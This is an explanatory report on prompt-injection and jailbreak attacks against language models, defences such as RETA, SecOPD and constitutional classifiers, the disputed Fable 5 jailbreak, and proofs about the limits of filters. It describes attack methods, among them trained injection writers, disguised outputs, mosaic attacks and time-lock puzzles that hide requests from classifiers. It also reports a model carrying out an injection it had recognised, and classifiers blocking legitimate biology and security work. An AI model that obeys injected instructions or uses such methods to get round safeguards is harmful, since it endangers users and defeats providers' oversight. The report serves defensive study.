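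Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies, so an exact-match check would have blocked every capture. But the agent never faced such a check and had no reason to ask for the code in another form. The Nevan study covers many models without defenses, while Deep and colleagues tested many defenses on one model. Both teams advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts, and their results support that advice better than they support any particular method of guarding a secret there.

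### PISmith, an attacker that learns

Text searches like those of Nasr and colleagues start over for each target task. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one small model to write injections for many tasks. The model needs no access to the target's internals and learns only from whether each attempt works.

Training an attacker with reinforcement learning is difficult against a strong defence because almost every attempt fails. In the standard method, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in ten works, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets a weight of (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and each failure gets about −0.33. If none works, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. PISmith increases the weight of rare successes by a factor of up to five. It also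 rewards variety when the attempts grow too similar, to keep the attacker from settling on one idea too early.

Yin and colleagues tested PISmith on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, across 13 sets of tasks involving questions, documents and code. Two kinds of fixed attack succeeded on 4 and 7 per cent of tasks on average. After training on only 100 examples from one of the sets, PISmith succeeded on 87 per cent of single attempts and on almost every task within ten attempts. Without its two changes to the standard method, it succeeded on 5 per cent of single attempts.

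The researchers also tested seven other defences on a small Qwen model. Those that left the model useful were easy to beat, and those that resisted PISmith blocked so much harmless text that the model did its ordinary work badly.

PISmith was less successful against agents on AgentDojo, where it succeeded on 24 per cent of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, rising to 52 per cent after more varied training. The models tested were small, and *PISmith* does not show how larger ones would do. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini still failed against a leading model and so had no successes to learn from. A staged training method worked significantly better, so larger models may be harder to attack but still vulnerable.

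### Training models to resist adaptive attacks

Two later methods are meant to make training withstand adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, which trains an agent to check whether each planned tool call follows from the user's request. An attacker can disguise an instruction in many ways but can't change what the user asked for. If the user asked only for a delivery date, no wording in the courier's email should make a change of address part of the task.

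SecOPD, by Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, addresses a weakness in how earlier methods grade replies. A model may answer the user correctly and then also obey the injection. Earlier methods give the whole reply one grade, but SecOPD grades each token. The model in training writes a reply to a text that contains an injection. An unchanged copy of the original model then reads the text without the injection and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's score is

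ln(probability from the original model) − ln(probability from the model in training).

Suppose the assistant tells the customer that her lamp will arrive on Tuesday, then adds an advertisement, as instructed in the email. If the model in training and the original model both give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9, the token scores zero. If the model in training gives the advertisement's first word a probability of 0.8 and the original model gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.7. Training makes that word less likely and leaves the probability of "Tuesday" unchanged.

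| Method and model | Adaptive test | Attack success without it | With it | Ordinary performance without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | Six attacks, 40 agent tasks | 32.1% | 2.92% | 61.9% | 60.8% |
| RETA, Llama-3.1-8B | Six attacks, 40 agent tasks | 14.2% | 3.75% | 48.5% | 45.4% |
| SecOPD, Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith, ten tries at each of 1,024 text tasks | 97.9% | 9.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

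For RETA, ordinary performance is the share of 97 agent tasks completed without an attack. For SecOPD, it is the average score on seven tests, including AgentDojo, where the score fell from 92.8 to 90.7 per cent.

Both results are encouraging, but RETA's comes from a small sample, with seven successful attacks in 240 trials (2.92 per cent). In some of those attacks, the model recognized the injection in its reasoning but carried it out anyway. The model also sometimes refused to use information from outside text that the user's task required.

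SecOPD's sample is larger, but the PISmith test covered only written replies. On agent tasks, Peng and colleagues ran a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. Their method also assumes that the application correctly labels untrusted text, so it would not help with an email that the customer pastes into her message. It does not address jailbreaks either.

Attack success rates against models trained with Meta-SecAlign vary widely between tests. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with this method, and the PISmith attack succeeded on 94.0 per cent of tasks within ten tries. He, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B the same way and measured an average attack success rate of 12.5 per cent. Their model was much smaller, and their tasks required correct tool calls, which a weak model often gets wrong whether the instructions come from the user or the attacker. A low attack success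 rate can therefore reflect a model's limited ability as well as its security.

### When more attack data makes things worse

Providers commonly use an automated attacker to find injections and then train the model on them, as *PIPETTE* (2026) describes. This should help if the attacks are varied, but *AutoPI* (2026) points out that most automated attackers aren't designed to find substantially different attacks, and an attacker rewarded only for success has an incentive to repeat whatever works.

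In a pilot experiment for RETA, researchers added injections from an automated attacker to a model's training data. The model became better at resisting the kinds of attack in that data, but an unfamiliar kind succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time, up from 25.7. The generated injections had clustered around two templates, and the model had learned to recognize those. When the researchers also rewarded the attacker for new strategies, the success rate of another unfamiliar attack fell from 50 to 20 per cent over the course of training. Without that reward, it rose from 20 to 25 per cent.

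Companies' own test results need similar care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the Beam model in which the security company Gray Swan recorded 85 agent sessions, inserted injections from its automated attacker Shade, and replayed each session from that point. Shade had trained against Claude models, so its injections may exploit Claude's weaknesses better than Beam's. The report therefore warns against simple comparisons between models. Replaying a session that a different model began can also produce odd behavior.

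### What a 1 per cent success rate means

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance is 99.996 per cent, and the attacker can expect about ten successes.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 | At least one success in 1,000 |
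|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 5 per cent over 1,000 attempts, a defence can let through no more than about one attempt in 20,000. A test with 40 tasks can't establish a rate that low.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Some targets are much harder than others, so an attack that has failed repeatedly on one target is likely to fail on it again. In PISmith's first results against GPT-5-nano, the single-attempt success rate was 24 per cent. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 94 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure was 38 per cent because the successes were concentrated on some tasks. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on 1 per cent of targets and never on the rest, so repeating it on the same target would gain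 nothing.

An attacker who studies each failure can raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, however, most of the gain came from making more attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, fixed jailbreaks beat the strongest defence on 11. An attacker with ten attempts beat it on 41 without seeing the replies and on 48 when it could read them.

The defender can also stop an attacker partway through a series of attempts. Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed 13 tries to beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro but 110 to beat GPT-5 Mini with MELON, and a provider that logs failed attempts is more likely to notice an attacker who needs 110. A thief can reduce the risk of being noticed by pasting a few drafts of the courier's email into the lamp shop's assistant from each of several customer accounts, and sending the email to real customers only after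 a draft has worked.

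## Claude Fable 5 and the classifiers around it

A thief who tests drafts on the lamp shop's assistant threatens one shop and its customers. A user who asks for ransomware or help with a biological weapon is trying to get past rules the provider applies to everyone, and could do far more damage by succeeding. Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests and also uses classifiers to score conversations with its strongest models. In June 2026, a dispute over whether someone had bypassed these classifiers took one of its models, Claude Fable 5, off the market for nearly three weeks.

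### How a classifier learns what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method. The method starts with a constitution, a written list of the content to allow and the content to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, or with producing them on a larger scale. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block too many harmless questions about chemistry.

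A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Other software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the training data contains many versions of each kind of request. Anthropic adds harmless questions from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole collection. To cover a new danger, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

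The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. At each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears. The software has to stop the reply promptly, though. In one test, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one attack look like a complete success.

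Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A high threshold might catch 90 of them and block 0.05 per cent of the rest, or about 500 harmless requests. A lower threshold might catch 99 but block 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000. One of those might come from a lamp customer who has broken an energy-saving bulb and wants to know how dangerous the mercury vapor is. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

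### The first version

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice usually can't tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation as an illustration, taking the 60 per cent figure from their most successful tester. A real attacker could improve these odds by asking again.

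They first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got the model to answer them all. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it far too strict for real use.

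A later version had smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of allowed content. Researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86 per cent worked on a model without classifiers and 4.4 per cent worked on a model with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

These two results describe different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, while the version with few refusals had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer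 was detailed enough, which is help a criminal would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have updated them.

### A cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the old design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Such disguises make the model less capable, though a better one might do less damage. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32 per cent.

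The new classifier reads the question and the reply together. This halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50 per cent more to run. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by adding a cheap first stage, a probe that scores Claude's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs very little computing because Claude has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the software then combines the two scores:

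final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A score of zero means harm is as likely as not, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. The software blocks the exchange if the final score is above the threshold.

Training a probe to score unfinished replies is difficult because two replies may open with the same harmless sentence before one of them turns dangerous. Since the training labels apply to whole replies, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm. The probe is then penalised almost nothing for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply.

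| | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Over 3,000 hours by people | 10,000 generated jailbreaks | 1,736 hours by people |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% succeeded | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

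A high-risk vulnerability is a technique that gets a guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 1 per cent figure, which applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4.

The new system uses much less computing, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the old design. At the old rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference. Expert attackers with automated tools also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. The new design probably explains less of the drop in refusals since 2025 than it appears to, because Cunningham and colleagues' own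 copy of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity, to a small group of organizations that defend important software.

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. This makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admitted that they would flag some harmless requests.

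Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the system only briefly but made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect an attacker before any large-scale misuse.

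Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models and had not told the users affected. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, it apologized, made the restriction visible, and warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers. Hiding the restriction was a mistake even if few people encountered it, because a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may take it for the best the model can do.

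### A disputed jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by prompting it with several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots and described getting useful answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released the model's supposed system prompt.

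Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers were still working. Some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used Fable 5 to produce truly dangerous content.

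Anthropic and Pliny were using different definitions of a jailbreak. If a jailbreak is any input that obtains forbidden output, some of Pliny's examples may qualify. Anthropic required the output to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That is a sensible test of how urgent a problem is, but outsiders can't easily apply it because they have only screenshots, not Anthropic's records of which model wrote each answer.

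### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

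Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. By Anthropic's account, the government considered this a way to bypass the safeguards and therefore a threat to national security.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It tested other models on the same tasks, and many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

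Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

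The 99 per cent figure covers only one known technique, and Nasr and colleagues' tests show that such a figure may mean little against an attacker who can revise the technique. The fix that helped settle the dispute also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### What counted as a bypass

Anthropic's case rests on what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets the threshold so that the classifiers block some requests that are almost certainly harmless, because this makes them less likely to miss a dangerous one. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may reach only this margin. Anthropic later published the categories that it uses for cybersecurity:

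| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defenses by attacking them, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
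| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

If other models could find the same vulnerabilities, that part of the Amazon report belongs in the low-risk category, and Anthropic's account is convincing. The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The safeguards seem to have failed here by Anthropic's own categories, even though an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku 4.5.

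The government had reason to say that the safeguards had failed, even though Anthropic could reasonably reply that the failure gave attackers nothing new. A ban on foreign users makes sense if the model offers them a capability they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison suggests that this technique did not provide one, and the government's decision to lift the controls after 18 days is consistent with that. But officials who saw the report in June could not have known what else the same technique might make possible. Investigating first would have been less disruptive, but cutting off access immediately was safer if the technique turned out to be general.

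### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four scales:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
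- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers may raise the final level if the formula underestimates the danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

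Anthropic illustrates the scales with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A zero on that scale ends the scoring, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy it is to use. The same jailbreak would have been rated higher in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, because the attacker would have gained much more from it.

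By this method, the Amazon technique would probably also score CJS-0, provided that Anthropic's comparison with other models was complete. One difficulty with the framework is that the score depends on which tools are already public, including Anthropic's own earlier models. As companies release stronger models, the same bypass gets a lower severity score, even though an attacker could still do the same harm with it. The framework is useful for deciding whether one jailbreak adds to the danger, but a government can't use it to judge whether the general level of danger has become too high.

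The provider also benefits from a low score. Sharing the framework with competitors and officials helps only if they can run their own tests. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models and safeguards for this purpose, and it pays outside researchers to look for jailbreaks.

### An outside test of three models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, on topics including fraud, hacking and child exploitation. All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In the search attack, another model tried many versions of a prompt and developed the promising ones. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrote the request once, without feedback, for example by claiming authority or inventing a role. An attack counted as a success only if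 at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
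| Cybersecurity requests, both attacks | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

The newest model did worst overall. Fable 5 did better under the search attack mostly because it returned a reply to only 56 per cent of all attempts, compared with 91 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the search worked about equally well on both. The models differed much more under persuasion. Fable 5.1 was especially weak on psychological manipulation, where 45.6 per cent of attacks succeeded.

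Part of the gap between the two Fable models may come from differences in how they were tested. Months after testing Fable 5, Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, and did not try that attacker on Fable 5. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.

The results are also better evidence about the models' training than about Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the ten categories, such as hate speech and white-collar crime, are outside the areas Anthropic says its new classifiers cover. Franco did not model the filters that surround a deployed product, although some of the empty replies may have come from them. Cybersecurity is the clearest area of overlap, and there both Fable models resisted far better than Opus 4.8. That result is consistent with working classifiers, but better training could also have produced it.

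### Blocked biologists and security workers

Many of the people whose work Fable 5 blocked had good reasons for their requests. Companies hire security workers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Biologists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier receives the same words whether they come from a hospital laboratory or a weapons program. The launch figure of less than 5 per cent of sessions doesn't show how often these users are affected, because an average over all customers can be low even if a virologist gets the weaker model nearly every time.

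The complaint was strongest in biology. Anthropic admits in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Within two months, it had decided that most of what it was blocking was safe to allow. On 7 August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, it announced that biology requests now went to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often.

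Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that it let everyone else use Fable 5 while the company built a narrower one, and that waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, particularly since blocked users could still get answers from another model. The argument is weaker for professional researchers. After the August update, Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

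Anthropic improved its cybersecurity filter and also widened what the model is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of the company's coding tool can expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which was sensible because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic continued to redirect requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission.

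A better classifier can't fully solve this problem, because a legitimate tester and a criminal may send identical requests. Anthropic has therefore set up programs that verify security workers and life scientists and give them looser safeguards. Access then depends on the useful evidence, which is who the person is and what they are authorized to do. But verification favors established institutions. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, was available only to a set of US organizations, which left out foreign laboratories and most independent researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the next model, in which flagged questions go to weaker models and verification is available to people whose work suffers as a result.

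## What has been proved about the limits of filters

A better classifier can miss fewer dangerous requests and block fewer harmless ones. Several groups of researchers have proved mathematical results that bear on whether any filter could avoid mistakes altogether. Each proof rests on assumptions, and most of the debate is about how well those assumptions fit a real hosted model.

### A prompt long enough to change a model's behavior

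Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. The bad component's weight, α, is its share of the mixture before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make α tiny, but Wolf and colleagues assume that it stays above zero. A second number, β, measures how easily the two components can be told apart by their text. The paper scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ.

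Under these assumptions, they prove that some prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. In experiments with Llama models, they found plausible values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε set at 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

| Weight of the bad component | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
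|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million (ln(1/α) = 18) | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10.7 trillion (ln(1/α) = 30) | 6.7 | 1.7 |

Making the bad component about 160,000 times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences to the attack.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. If β is 5, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in its favor by about e⁵, or 148. Starting from 1 in 66 million, the odds are still about 20 to 1 against the bad component after three sentences. After four they are 7 to 1 in its favor, and after five they are about 1,100 to 1.

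Common defenses force the attacker to write more but don't prevent the attack. The length of text that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the provider generates 100 replies and sends only the best one, the attacker needs ln(100)/β more sentences, which is less than one when β is 5.

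Safety training could even shorten the attack. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher in a Llama model after safety training than before. They conjecture that the training may make bad behavior rarer but also more distinct.

The theorem has several limits. It covers only the model, so a separate classifier might detect several sentences of unpleasant text and block them. It guarantees bad behavior only in the next sentence, which is far less than a long, accurate set of weapon instructions. The experiments measured traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and used a retrained copy of the model in place of the bad component, which nobody can extract. If β shrinks as the prompt grows, the attack needs more text than the formula predicts.

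Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could, in theory, protect a model. But their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, and a shorter prompt might also work, so a provider can't use the formula to choose a safe limit. A limit of four sentences would also leave the lamp shop's customers unable to do much.

### Judging a reply by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters instead of models. They distinguish rules about form, like a list of banned words, from rules about meaning, like a ban on programs that damage a computer. Software can check a word list perfectly. For rules about what a program does, they apply Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that such questions are undecidable. This means no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program.

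No filter can always tell whether a program would delete a user's files. If one could, it could also tell whether any harmless calculation finishes, because adding an instruction to delete the files at the end of the calculation creates a program that deletes them only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

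Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models, whose replies have a maximum length. With that maximum, a perfect filter could in principle be a complete list of forbidden replies. However, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10⁵³⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Nobody could check them one by one, although a practical filter might still judge many of them easily.

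They therefore prove another result for replies of limited length. Suppose a rule forbids any reply that its reader can decode into something forbidden, and the model can encode its replies in any way the user requests. If the filter doesn't know which code the user chose, even "Your lamp arrives on Tuesday" could stand for a forbidden message, so the filter has to block every reply or allow them all.

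Glukhov and colleagues note that this proof doesn't apply to a filter that reads both the user's request and the reply, as Anthropic's newer classifier does. Such a filter might read the instructions for the code, though the undecidable cases would remain.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) specifies more exactly when a perfect filter exists. If a model can produce every possible string of text, a filter can block everything a rule forbids and allow everything else only if an algorithm can decide whether any given string breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, any filter that catches every forbidden reply must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

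Amer and colleagues also consider harm that comes from what a reader does with a reply. They prove that a perfect filter is impossible if the reader carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They warn against treating this result as a theorem about persuasion, because people don't behave like that.

### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

Even a filter that classified every reply correctly could fail if an attacker combined several replies. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, but many of its parts have ordinary uses. A backup program also searches for files and encrypts them. An attacker could request each part in a separate conversation, so that no single conversation reveals the plan to build ransomware.

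Even if a filter allows only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", an attacker can get a forbidden text out of the model one binary digit at a time, provided the model will follow the necessary instructions. At eight digits per character, the lamp shop's code, LAMP20, would take 48 replies. Only a filter that allowed a single reply would prevent this, and it would make the assistant useless.

Mosaic attacks also have practical limits, because the attacker has to know which parts to request and how to fit them together. Any forbidden text can be assembled from permitted letters, for example, but only by someone who already knows the text. A person who can assemble working ransomware from ordinary functions probably needs less help than a novice who asks for the whole program. The attack is more worrying when the model can supply the plan as well as the parts.

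*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes to limit how much forbidden information an attacker can gather from a series of answers. Its mechanism guarantees this limit by adding randomness to the answers, and the paper shows that the guarantee makes them less useful. Even a little randomness could be a serious fault in an answer telling a lamp customer when her parcel will arrive.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

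A rule might be easy to decide in principle but take too long to check. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to prove a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a hidden message that takes little time to create but a long time to open. Opening it requires a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't help much. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number and keeps the remainder for the next step.

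A toy version of the puzzle starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use the factors to work out that two squarings give the same result. In a real puzzle, the factors are so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them. The sender, who chose the factors, can take the shortcut, while everyone else has to do all the squarings. The final number is the key to the hidden message.

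In the proof, a puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't. Without solving it, the filter can't tell the prompt from those of honest users, so it has to let the attack through or block honest users as well. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for which every such filter fails.

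These time-lock puzzles rely on the assumption that nobody can do the squarings much faster without knowing the factors. Decades of experience support this, but nobody has proved it, and a quantum computer could find the factors. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles from mathematical problems that may withstand quantum computers.

The proof also requires a large gap in computing power. If the model takes t steps, the formal theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t raised to some fixed power between 0 and 1. If that power were one half, a model that took a trillion steps could get prompts past filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. A classifier that used 1 per cent of the model's computing would take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not cover it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026),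 the published version of the paper, concludes that safety must get at least as many resources as capability, which may be good policy but goes further than the theorem.

A more common objection is that the theorem involves a strange model built to look for puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter models it can't inspect, so its filter must work on all of them. They also point out that flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016.

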